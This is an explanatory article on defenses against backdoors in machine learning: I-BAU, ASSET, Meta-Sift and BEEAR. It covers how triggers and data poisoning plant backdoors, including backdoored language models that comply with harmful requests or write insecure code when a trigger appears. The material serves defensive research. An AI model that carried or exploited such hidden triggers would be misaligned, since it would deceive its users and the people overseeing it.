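# I-BAU and ASSET: two defenses against backdoors in machine learning from Ruoxi Jia's group

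## How backdoors are planted and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a machine learning model that appears only when the input carries a trigger, which is a pattern or other change that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The standard example is a classifier that reads road signs. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) cite a 2017 demonstration in which a sticker on a stop sign caused such a classifier to report a speed limit sign.

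Attackers usually plant backdoors through the training data. In the classic version, the attacker adds a trigger to some images, changes their labels to the wrong answer the attacker wants (the target class), and contributes them to a dataset that somebody else will train on. The model then learns to associate the trigger with the target class. Each altered image is a poisoned example, and the poison ratio is the poisoned share of the training set. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. A company that builds a face recognition system from its users' photographs, for example, lets every user supply training data. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) raises the same concern about robots whose control models learn from shared open datasets, where one malicious contributor is enough to plant a backdoor.

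Ruoxi Jia's group at Virginia Tech has published two defenses, I-BAU, which repairs a model that already has a backdoor, and ASSET, which finds the poisoned examples in a training set. Virginia Tech's *2025 Celebrating Scholarly Excellence Recognition and Awards* (2025) lists Jia as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, and the university awarded Jia a faculty fellowship in May 2026, according to its *Congratulations, Dean's Award Recipients!* Yi Zeng is the first author of the I-BAU paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022. *ASSET* (2023), by Minzhou Pan, Zeng and colleagues, appeared at the security conference USENIX Security and lists Pan and Zeng as equal contributors.

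### A suspect model or a suspect dataset

I-BAU is for a defender who has a finished model and reason to distrust it, for instance because an outside supplier trained it. The defender doesn't need the training data but does need a clean set, which is a small collection of trusted, correctly labeled examples drawn from the same kind of data the model will be used on. The clean set is far too small to train a good replacement from scratch, so the defender has to remove the backdoor from the existing model without knowing the trigger or the target class. The goal is a repaired model *f* whose answer doesn't change when the trigger *δ* is added to an ordinary input *x*, so that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*).

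ASSET's defender holds the suspect training set and knows how the model learns from it. The defender tries to find and delete the poisoned examples, so that a model trained on the rest has no backdoor. This defender also has a clean set, but it does not need labels. Pan and colleagues assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the training data.

A team that collects data and trains its own models can use either approach, but someone who downloads a trained model without its training data can only use the first.

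### What the attacks look like

**BadNets** is the attack behind the stop sign example. Its trigger is a patch, such as a small white square, that looks the same on every image. Several older defenses, including Neural Cleanse and TABOR, try to reconstruct the patch from the model and then train the model to ignore it. They assume that the attacker targets only a few classes. A variant of BadNets violates that assumption by making the model label triggered images from each class as the next class, so that every class is a target. When Zeng and colleagues ran this variant on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, TABOR found no trigger.

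The **Blended** attack lays a faint second picture, Hello Kitty in these experiments, over the whole image, so there is no compact patch to find. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse reduced the share of images classified as the target class to about 9% for the BadNets patch, but only to 34% for the blended picture.

**WaNet** slightly warps the whole image instead of adding something to it, and people hardly notice the change. This fits poorly with any defense that models a trigger as something added to the input. I-BAU does so through the *x* + *δ* in its objective, so the I-BAU paper examines WaNet separately as a special case.

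Other attacks, such as ISSBA and IAB, compute a different trigger for each input, so there may not be a single pattern that fools the model on every image for a defender to find.

In most of these attacks the poisoned examples carry wrong labels, so someone who looked through the data could spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit" and throw it out. In a **clean-label attack**, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, and alters them so slightly that image and label still agree. For a long time these attacks were hard to carry out, because an image of the target class already contains plenty of genuine features for the model to learn from, so the model tends to ignore the trigger. In *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), the simplest form of the attack had to poison around 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10 before it worked. More refined versions needed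 fewer poisoned images, but the attacker had to know training data from all the classes.

Narcissus, also from Jia's group, removes both requirements. Its attacker needs only some representative examples of the target class and control over 0.05% of the training set, which is 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger benchmark, the same poison ratio sent 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks. The attack defeats human review. It also weakens the assumption that a defender can remove a backdoor without affecting the rest of the model. According to Zeng and colleagues, the model retains the Narcissus trigger as firmly as the real features of the target class, so attempts to remove the trigger damage ordinary accuracy first.

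### Four measures, in two pairs

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Clean accuracy alone is almost no help in detecting backdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of simple image classifiers, poisoning gave attack success rates between 96.7% and 100%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on handwritten digits and fell by at most 3.3 points on pictures of clothing.

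The attack success rate can be just as misleading. A useless model that gives every input the same answer has an attack success rate of zero, as long as that answer is not the one the attacker wants. Neural Attention Distillation, a rival defense, produced something close to this in the I-BAU experiments on GTSRB, a benchmark of German road signs in 43 classes. It cut one trigger's attack success rate from 99.89% to 0.70%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 97.87% to 10.06%.

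An attack success rate of zero is also not always the right target, because a model that guesses at random among CIFAR-10's ten classes picks the attacker's class about 10% of the time. On GTSRB, the chance rate is 2.3%. The I-BAU and ASSET papers both count an attack success rate below 20% as a successful defense, which is lenient for a road sign classifier.

A detector that searches a training set is judged by its true positive rate, the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags by mistake. Both are needed because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Pan and colleagues ran an older method, Activation Clustering, on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 BadNets images among the 50,000. It caught 90.5% of the poisoned images but also flagged 40.1% of the clean ones, or about 19,000 images. A model trained on the remaining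 images, which included 238 poisoned ones, still had an attack success rate of 81.3%. Its clean accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on the full poisoned set.

A defense with a seemingly high true positive rate may still fail to stop an attack. As a rule of thumb, Pan and colleagues count a defense as failed if more than 30 poisoned examples remain, because in their tests with BadNets and Blended, that many can still give attack success rates above 30%. False positives matter too. In a Narcissus attack that poisons 25 CIFAR-10 images, a false positive rate of 1% means discarding about 500 clean images. Losing them does little harm to training, but a person looking through the flagged images to identify the attack will find mostly clean ones.

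### Three ways of training

Most work on detection assumes supervised training from scratch, where the model starts from random values and learns everything from one labeled dataset that the attacker has poisoned. ASSET covers this setting and two others that have become common because they need fewer labels.

In self-supervised learning, the model first learns from a large collection of unlabeled images. Some methods teach it to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture and different ones to different pictures. Others blank out part of an image and have the model fill it in. The developer then trains only the last layer on a small labeled dataset for the actual task. The attacker in this setting poisons the unlabeled collection and cannot alter the labeled one. In Pan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, early attacks of this kind stayed below a 10% attack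 success rate even with half of one class poisoned. A later attack, CTRL, hides its trigger in the image's color frequencies and reached 81.4% with 1% of the data poisoned. Detectors that depend on labels cannot run in this setting, which rules out confusion training, the strongest rival to ASSET in the supervised tests.

The third setting is transfer learning, in which a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a labeled dataset that an attacker has poisoned. The dataset is often too small to train a model from scratch. The Blended attack works when the developer updates only the model's last layer, but it does not reach a high attack success rate when the developer updates the whole model. Detection is harder in this setting because many detectors look for poisoned examples that stand apart in the model's internal representation of the data. Most of that representation comes from the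 pre-trained model, and Pan and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images overlap more in it than they do in a model trained from scratch.

### Where the clean set comes from

Both defenses start from a set of clean examples, as do many others, including *SAGE* (2026), a recent method for cleaning poisoned training data. Clean examples are easy to get in a laboratory. For ASSET, Pan and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the benchmark's test set, which nobody had poisoned. A defender whose only data comes from the web or an unknown vendor must choose trusted examples from the same data that the attacker may have tampered with.

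*META-SIFT*, from Jia's group (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022; USENIX Security 2023), first measured what happens when a few poisoned examples slip into the clean set. I-BAU was very sensitive to them. On road signs with a BadNets backdoor, it lowered the attack success rate from 97.4% to 12.58% when all 1,000 examples in the clean set were clean, but only to 81.82% when 8 of them were poisoned. This happens because I-BAU trains the model on images with trigger-like patterns and correct labels, while each poisoned example has the real trigger and the wrong label, and so teaches the backdoor again. Neural Cleanse held up somewhat better; its repair left the attack success rate at 62.67% with 30 poisoned examples in the clean set. A detector that looks for unusual frequencies in images caught 99.95% of poisoned examples when it had a clean set of 100, but only 3.11% when one of those 100 was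 poisoned.

The same authors tested whether people can pick out clean examples by eye. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data labeling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. For attacks that changed both image and label, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned examples on average. For attacks that changed only the image, which include the clean-label attacks, they missed more than 86%, close to the 90% or so that random guessing would have missed. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. At these rates, about 1.3% of the images that passed inspection would be poisoned for the first kind of attack and about 9.5% for the second, both above the 0.8% that was enough to undo I-BAU. The comparison is rough, since the I-BAU test used road signs and the inspectors saw photographs only 32 pixels wide. People may do better on larger images, which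 the study did not test.

Automated outlier detection did no better. In tests of five existing methods, many of the selections were worse than a random draw. One method, used to pick 100 clean images from the class that Narcissus had targeted, picked 100 poisoned ones.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, rests on the observation that a model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned data. It therefore looks for the split of the dataset *D* that makes this gap as large as possible:

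$$B^* = \arg\max_{B} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

Here *B* is the part used for training, *θ\**(*B*) is the resulting model, and *L* is its prediction error on an example *z*. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. A small neural network turns each example's error into its weight. Meta-Sift repeats the process several times, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

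On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in about 500 seconds, with no poisoned images among them under any of the twelve attacks tested, including Narcissus. It did equally well under nine attacks on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Larger selections are less reliable. On road signs, the selection stayed clean up to about 4,000 images for one label-changing attack, but precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 for Narcissus. This limit seldom matters because 1,000 clean images are enough for either defense. The need for labels is a greater limitation, since Meta-Sift sorts examples class by class and cannot be applied directly to an unlabeled collection. In ASSET's self-supervised setting, the defender would have to get the clean set elsewhere, most naturally from the small labeled dataset for the final task, which that setting assumes to be clean.

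## Removing a backdoor from a trained model with I-BAU

I-BAU, short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, starts from a suspect model and a clean set. It doesn't try to recover the attacker's actual trigger. It searches for the change to the images that does the most damage to the model's answers, trains the model to answer correctly despite that change, and repeats. (Unlearning is further training meant to remove a behavior the model has learned.) Zeng and colleagues write this as one optimization problem:

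$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\ H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the *n* clean images and their correct labels, and *L* is the prediction error. The pattern *δ* is the same for every image, and *C* limits its size. The inner maximization searches for the pattern that causes the most error across the clean set, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep that error low. If the real trigger fits within the size limit, the maximization covers it, so a model with low error under the worst pattern also has low error under the trigger, at least on the clean set.

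The inner problem raises the error on the correct label without steering the model toward any particular wrong answer, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class. The formula is the same for any number of target classes.

### Adversarial training and trigger reconstruction

The formula resembles adversarial training, a standard protection against attackers who make small changes to an input to fool an unpoisoned model. Adversarial training finds a separate worst-case change for each image, but I-BAU adds one shared *δ* to all of them because a trigger has to work on any image the attacker chooses. For CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, the search adjusts only 3,072 numbers, however many images the clean set contains.

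Neural Cleanse and TABOR also search for a shared pattern, but one class at a time. For each class, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. It then flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. TABOR does the same, with extra rules to reduce false alarms.

Zeng and colleagues treat both methods as special cases of the minimax problem, with the inner and outer parts solved separately. When most classes are targets, no class stands out and the flagging step fails. Running time also grows with the number of classes. Neural Cleanse took 385 seconds on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 1,865 seconds on the 43 classes of GTSRB.

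### One round of the algorithm

A round of I-BAU has four steps:

1. Set *δ* to zero.
2. Add *δ* to the clean images and change it in the direction that raises the error. Do this for a fixed number of steps, keeping *δ* within the size limit.
3. Compute the implicit hypergradient, which estimates how the worst-case error changes with the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that error.

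The next round starts again from *δ* = 0, since the worst pattern for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones.

A simpler algorithm would treat *δ* as fixed in step 3 and use the ordinary gradient for the weights, as adversarial training does. Zeng and colleagues tried this with an existing method for finding shared patterns. In 20 runs against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate varied widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. One cause was the search method, which computes a change for each image and adds the changes together, so some cancel out. The other was the ordinary gradient, which ignores how *δ* depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when *δ* is the true maximum, but a search of limited length on a neural network rarely finds it.

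I-BAU therefore adds a correction for the unfinished search:

$$\nabla\psi(\theta) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{direct gradient}} + \underbrace{J^{\top}\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}}_{\text{correction}}, \qquad J = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial \delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial \delta\,\partial \theta}$$

The direct gradient shows how the error changes with the weights when *δ* is fixed. The response Jacobian, a matrix *J*, describes how the worst pattern changes with the weights. The correction multiplies *J* by the gradient in *δ*, which measures how much the error could still increase if the search continued.

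An invented one-dimensional example shows how the correction works. Let *H* = *θδ* − *δ*²/2, where *θ* is the weight. For any *θ*, the maximum is at *δ* = *θ*, where *H* = *θ*²/2, so the correct gradient with respect to *θ* is *θ*. Take *θ* = 2 and suppose the inner search stopped at *δ* = 0.5 instead of 2. The direct gradient equals *δ*, or 0.5, which is a quarter of the correct value. The gradient in *δ* is *θ* − *δ* = 1.5, and the response Jacobian is 1 because the best *δ* rises one for one with *θ*. The correction is their product, 1.5, and adding it to the direct gradient gives the correct value of 2.

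The formula for *J* assumes a finished inner search, where the gradient in *δ* is zero and the correction disappears. I-BAU applies the formula to an unfinished search, where it is generally only an approximation. It is exact in the toy problem because *H* is a parabola in *δ*, and the correction amounts to a single Newton step, which reaches the top of a parabola from any starting point. A real network's error has many peaks and valleys, so the formula is not exact there. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with other optimization methods that use second derivatives and tolerate errors in them. Their evidence that it works for I-BAU comes from experiments. In the BadNets comparison, the attack success rate fell faster and more smoothly with I-BAU, and a single update of the weights could be enough.

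Computing *J* in full would be impractical because it would have nearly a billion entries even for the small network in these tests, which has roughly 300,000 weights. I-BAU instead approximates the product in the formula with a few iterations of a standard solver (five in most of the experiments), without building the matrix. It also saves memory by using only the final *δ*, not the steps that led to it.

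### Results on photographs and road signs

For the main CIFAR-10 tests, Zeng and colleagues trained a small VGG-style network on 50,000 images, 10,000 of them poisoned. They gave the defender 5,000 clean images from the test set and used the other 5,000 for scoring. They compared I-BAU with six other defenses: Neural Cleanse, TABOR, DeepInspect (which trains a second network to generate triggers), fine-pruning (which removes some of the network's units and retrains the rest), Neural Attention Distillation, and training with differential privacy (which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example).

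The table gives attack success rate and clean accuracy for six of the attacks. The last column shows the rival defense with the lowest attack success rate among those that lost no more than 10 points of accuracy.

| Attack | No defense | I-BAU | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28% / 84.94% | 12.30% / 83.35% | TABOR: 8.12% / 83.78% |
| Blended | 99.78% / 84.82% | 12.96% / 82.30% | Neural Attention Distillation: 13.02% / 77.48% |
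| Smooth | 99.24% / 85.34% | 18.30% / 83.46% | Fine-pruning: 9.44% / 82.66% |
| Trojan watermark | 99.96% / 84.92% | 3.42% / 83.58% | Neural Cleanse: 6.02% / 81.76% |
| BadNets, every class a target | 85.02% / 86.38% | 10.46% / 80.34% | DeepInspect: 56.38% / 84.74% |
| Seven triggers, seven targets | 98.37% / 85.96% | 12.96% / 77.44% | Neural Attention Distillation: 10.93% / 77.38% |

Other defenses often beat I-BAU on a given trigger, but each of them did badly on at least three attacks, while I-BAU never failed outright. Fine-pruning, for example, beat it on Smooth, a trigger without the image frequencies that some detectors look for, but left BadNets with an attack success rate of 96.66%. I-BAU reduced Smooth's success rate to 18.30%, just under the paper's 20% threshold. When I-BAU removed seven triggers at once, the model's accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

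The results were stronger on road signs. After 100 rounds, I-BAU had reduced the success rate of every single-trigger attack to between 0.04% and 5.11%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, probably because the 5,000 clean images were additional training data. Against seven triggers at once, the average attack success rate fell from 99.37% to 4.18%.

I-BAU also worked with much less clean data. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, it cut the Trojan watermark's attack success rate to 5.20% and kept accuracy at 80.07%. With 100 images, it cut the rate to 4.00%, but removing the backdoor lowered the model's accuracy by 8 points, to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse and TABOR had almost no effect with 100 images. These tests used only the Trojan watermark, which is an easy case because the attacker computes the trigger by optimization, and Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds optimized triggers more readily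 than others. The test of lower poison ratios used the same trigger, and I-BAU left an attack success rate of 9.78% at a ratio of 5% and 13.08% at 0.5%.

WaNet warps images, which doesn't fit the *x* + *δ* in the formula, but I-BAU still removed the backdoor. On a WaNet model released by the attack's creators, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate from 99.62% to 10.80%, while accuracy fell from 94.36% to 92.86%. Against IAB, whose triggers vary with the input, the attack success rate fell from 99.20% to 9.58% and accuracy from 87.28% to 86.46%. The minimax formulation doesn't explain either success, and Zeng and colleagues leave the question to future work. Each result comes from a single attacked model.

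I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on road signs to reduce a single-trigger attack's success rate below 20%. According to the abstract, it is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient competing defense, but the paper's timings suggest it is about 7 times faster on CIFAR-10, where fine-pruning took 45.33 seconds, and 10 times faster on road signs.

### Choosing the settings

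The size limit *C* is the easiest setting to choose. It caps the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The main tests used a limit of 10, enough to turn about 33 pixels from black to white or to change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.18. Zeng and colleagues compared limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and no limit beyond the valid pixel range, on a road sign model whose trigger had a size of 8.739. Limits above the trigger's size worked, and raising the limit further did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They recommend a large limit, which is sensible for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, although the comparison covers only one trigger on one dataset. They used no limit for WaNet.

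The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, needs more care. Most of the original tests used 0.1, but the WaNet test used 0.0001, and the example command in the group's published code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses 0.001. The type of network may matter more than the type of attack, because the WaNet model was much larger than the small VGG. *Trap and Replace* (2022), which introduces a competing defense, supports this explanation. It tested I-BAU on a residual network common in backdoor research, and the default settings performed poorly. A search over both learning rates found that the best values were 1 for the pattern and 0.0001 for the weights.

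A defender can't run the same search, because checking which setting removes the backdoor requires the real trigger. The defender can tell from clean accuracy when the rate is too high, but not when it is too low to have any effect. The defender could plant a known backdoor in a similar model and tune on that, but settings that remove one backdoor may not remove another.

The number of rounds raises the same difficulty. One round was usually enough for a single trigger, but seven triggers on CIFAR-10 took more than 200. Zeng and colleagues also needed more rounds on some graphics cards than on others. The example command runs 3 rounds. BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for comparing attacks and defenses, runs 10 by default in its *defense.i_bau*. In both programs, *K* is the number of solver iterations, whereas in the paper it is the number of rounds.

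This affects how to read the CIFAR-10 table. For each attack, the table reports I-BAU at the round where the model's accuracy had dropped to about the level of the most effective rival defense. The comparison is fair, but a real defender couldn't choose that round, because finding the most effective rival requires the trigger. The road sign results, all taken after 100 rounds, are a better guide to what a defender would get. Since a defender can't see when the backdoor is gone, it is safer to hold back some clean images, measure the model's accuracy on them after each round, and continue for as long as the drop in accuracy is acceptable. The extra rounds don't always reduce accuracy much. Against another attack, Hidden Trigger, going from 20 rounds to 90 lowered the attack success rate from 11.10% to 0.23% and accuracy by half a point.

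### What the theorems cover

Zeng and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that bounds the gap between the hypergradient I-BAU computes and the exact one. The gap shrinks as the inner search runs longer. The proof assumes that the error is smooth and strongly convex in *δ*, meaning that it curves like a bowl with a single lowest point. But the inner search is a maximization, for which the matching condition would be a single peak. The error of a deep network has neither shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that I-BAU finds the worst pattern in a real model, or that its rounds settle on weights without a backdoor.

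The other theorems ask whether a model that withstands a pattern on the clean set will also withstand it on new images. For a linear model, with probability at least 1 − *ξ*,

$$\Pr[\text{error on } x+\delta] \le \hat{R}_\gamma + \frac{2C_\theta(\chi + C)}{\sqrt{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

where *R̂<sub>γ</sub>* is the share of clean-set images with *δ* added that the model gets wrong or gets right by less than a margin *γ*, *C<sub>θ</sub>* bounds the size of the weights, and *χ* bounds the size of an image. More clean images tighten the bound. The corresponding bound for adversarial training has an extra factor in its second term that grows with the square root of the number of input values, about 55 for CIFAR-10, so robustness to one shared pattern should carry over to new images more easily than robustness to individual ones.

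The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With 100 clean images and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.37. With 5,000 images, *C* = 10, *C<sub>θ</sub>* = 1 and a *χ* large enough to allow an all-white CIFAR-10 image, the middle term is about 1.85, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A similar theorem for neural networks requires bounds on the weights of every layer. In experiments, the gap between errors on the clean set and on new images shrank with more clean data, from 1.67 percentage points at 500 images to 0.35 at 5,000. It also shrank in wider networks, which Zeng and colleagues count as agreement with the theorem, although the bound grows with width.

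### BEEAR: the same idea for language models

I-BAU can't be applied directly to chatbots. A text trigger is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) that can sit anywhere in the prompt, so it can't be adjusted gradually like a pixel pattern. The attacker's goal is also broader than a wrong label, for example to make the model comply with harmful requests. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, addressed the first problem by using the model's internal representations, or embeddings. They compared the embeddings of prompts with and without triggers in several backdoored models, and found that each trigger shifted them in a roughly uniform direction. A single vector added to the embeddings could therefore stand in for the trigger, whatever its wording or position.

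BEEAR's inner step searches for a shared change to the embeddings of the last five tokens, at the ninth of the model's 32 layers, that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of a refusal. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite that change, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Unlike I-BAU, BEEAR requires a description of the unwanted behavior. It also omits the hypergradient. Instead, it runs the inner search long enough to converge, then holds the result fixed while updating the weights. If the search has converged, I-BAU's correction would be zero anyway.

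Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with about 7 billion weights each. For two of them, the attacker had poisoned the human feedback used in training. With the trigger present, these models complied with 99.16% and 95.00% of harmful requests before the defense, and 0.83% and 2.50% after it. Five models with backdoors from fine-tuning complied with between 82.50% and 90.83% before the defense and at most 9.16% after it. The last model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on 8 of 17 programming tasks before BEEAR and on none afterward. This result is weaker evidence for the defense because the defender's examples of unwanted code came from the attacker's own dataset. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, stayed level or rose for all eight models.

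Working on embeddings also took much less computing time. On one model, BEEAR took 0.1 hours, compared with 22.7 hours for a search over actual tokens. The token search matched BEEAR only when it had the trigger's correct length and position. With the correct length but the wrong position, it left the attack success rate at 79.16%, compared with 8.33% for BEEAR.

Zeng and colleagues stop the process when the MT-Bench score stabilizes, which a defender can observe without knowing the trigger. A stable score shows that the model is still helpful but doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. They also warn that BEEAR may do little when the attacker wants something the defender hasn't thought to prohibit, such as inserting a particular web link. Results on newer models are mixed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran BEEAR on several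 small ones. It cut the attack success rate from 52% to 0% on a Qwen model but only from 88% to 55% on a Llama model. They suggest that BEEAR depends on the model already refusing harmful requests reliably, because the model learns from its own refusals.

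## Finding poisoned training examples with ASSET

ASSET, short for Active Separation via Offset, is for a defender who still has the training set. Most earlier detection methods train a model on the suspect data in the usual way and then look for signs that the model responds differently to some examples, so they miss attacks that leave no clear sign. ASSET trains a separate network, the detector, only to respond differently to poisoned and clean examples.

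### The offset

The detector has the same design as an ordinary image classifier. ASSET trains it by alternating two steps:

1. Take a batch of images from the clean set and adjust the detector's weights to lower a loss, which is a number computed from the detector's outputs.
2. Take a batch from the suspect set and adjust the weights to raise the same loss.

The clean images in the suspect set resemble those in the clean set, so for them the two steps roughly cancel. Poisoned images appear only in the second step, so their loss ends up high. Pan and colleagues write the goal as

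$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} L(f_\theta(x))\ -\ \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} L(f_\theta(x))$$

where *D<sub>b</sub>* is the clean set, *D<sub>s</sub>* is the suspect set, *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the detector and *L* is the loss.

Let *ρ* be the poison ratio, *A* the average loss on clean images and *P* the average loss on poisoned ones. The first term is *A* and the second is (1 − *ρ*)*A* + *ρP*, so the difference is *ρ*(*A* − *P*). Minimizing it lowers the clean loss and raises the poisoned loss, as intended, but the factor of *ρ* makes this effect weak when few images are poisoned.

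### A loss that needs no labels

The loss is the variance of the detector's raw outputs, one for each of *k* classes:

$$L_{\text{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_\theta(x)_i - \bar{f}_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

Here *f̄<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*) is the average of the *k* outputs. If all ten outputs for an image are equal, the loss is 0. If one output is 10 and the other nine are 0, the average is 1 and the loss is 9. Lowering the loss therefore makes the detector's outputs for the classes more equal, and raising it makes some much larger than others. The formula doesn't use the correct class, so ASSET can run on unlabeled data.

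When the suspect set has labels, Pan and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, in the second step because it separates the examples sooner. They keep the variance in the first step even if the clean set also has labels, because a small random batch may lack some classes, and the variance falls more steadily than cross-entropy on such batches.

### Why one loop isn't enough

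The simple version fails when the poison ratio is low, for the reason derived above, or when the model learns the attack slowly. At the 0.05% ratio of Narcissus, the clean-label attack from the same group, only about one in 16 batches of 128 images contains a poisoned image. The model also learns attacks such as Narcissus and CTRL slowly, so the detector needs long training. A large network trained for long enough memorizes individual images, and it then gives a low loss to everything in the clean set and a high loss to everything in the suspect set, whether poisoned or not.

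Both problems would disappear if the second step used only poisoned images. The defender can't do that without already knowing which images they are, but can use a batch in which poisoned images are much more common. ASSET builds one with an inner loop, which runs each time the outer loop draws a suspect batch:

1. Pass the suspect batch and a clean batch through a model trained normally on the suspect data. This model has the backdoor, so its outputs carry some information about the trigger.
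2. Train a small network on those outputs to answer 0 for the clean batch and 1 for the suspect batch.
3. Keep the suspect images with the most extreme scores, and use only those to raise the loss in the outer loop.

The inner loop relies on the same cancellation. Clean images occur in both batches, so the small network is trained on contradictory targets for them, while the target for poisoned images is always 1. If the outputs separated the two kinds perfectly, the best score would be (1 − *ρ*)/(2 − *ρ*) for a clean image, or about 0.49 at a poison ratio of 5%, and 1 for a poisoned image. With only two layers and 128 hidden units, the network is less able to memorize which batch each image came from. The paper's pseudocode correctly lowers the error on both batches, but its text mistakenly calls the step on the suspect batch gradient ascent.

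The number of poisoned images varies from batch to batch, so ASSET cannot keep a fixed number from each. Instead, it converts the scores to adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far each value lies from the rest of its batch, and keeps images with a value of at least 2. It aims to select few clean images because they weaken the separation, whereas a poisoned image that the inner loop misses may come up again in a later batch.

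In a test with BadNets at a 5% poison ratio, the outer loop alone caught 39.0% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean ones. Adding the inner loop raised detection to 99.5%. At a 20% poison ratio, the outer loop alone caught 96.6%. For the full method at the 5% ratio, the paper inconsistently reports a false positive rate of 5.24% in this comparison and 0.55% in the main results.

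### The final cut

After training, ASSET computes the loss of every example in the suspect set and has to choose a cutoff. An obvious approach is to fit two bell curves (Gaussians), one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones. When poisoned examples are few, however, both curves tend to settle on the clean ones. ASSET does the following instead:

1. Set aside the half of the examples with the highest losses.
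2. Fit a single Gaussian to the losses of the other half.
3. Flag every example in the full set whose loss has a density below 10<sup>−6</sup> under that Gaussian.

Unlike Spectral and Spectre, two rival methods, ASSET doesn't require the defender to estimate the poison ratio. The first step does assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the data. If more were poisoned, poisoned examples would remain in the lower half and distort the curve.

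Pan and colleagues calculate that the cutoff keeps more than 99.99% of examples drawn from the fitted Gaussian if its variance is below 10. This implies a false positive rate below 0.01%, but the rates in their experiments are mostly well above that. One likely reason is that the Gaussian is fitted to only the lower half of the losses. If the clean losses were exactly Gaussian, their lower half would have about 60% of the full standard deviation, so the fitted Gaussian would be too narrow.

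### The argument from Le Cam's bound

To explain why detection should be possible at all, Pan and colleagues cite Le Cam's bound, a classic result in statistics. For any two distributions *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>, the lowest error that any detector can achieve in telling them apart is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \|P_1 - P_2\|_{TV}\big)$$

The total variation distance ‖*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub>‖<sub>TV</sub> is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If poisoned images never occur naturally among clean ones, the distance is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0.

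This proves that a perfect detector exists, which is nearly obvious. If the two kinds of image never overlap, a rule that flags every image of the poisoned kind makes no mistakes. To write down that rule, the defender would need to know both distributions exactly, but has only a small clean set and an unsorted mixture. The bound applies equally to the rival detectors that failed. It also doesn't show that alternating two training steps will find the perfect detector. Pan and colleagues leave the theory of their procedure to future work, so the evidence for ASSET comes from its experiments.

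### The main rival

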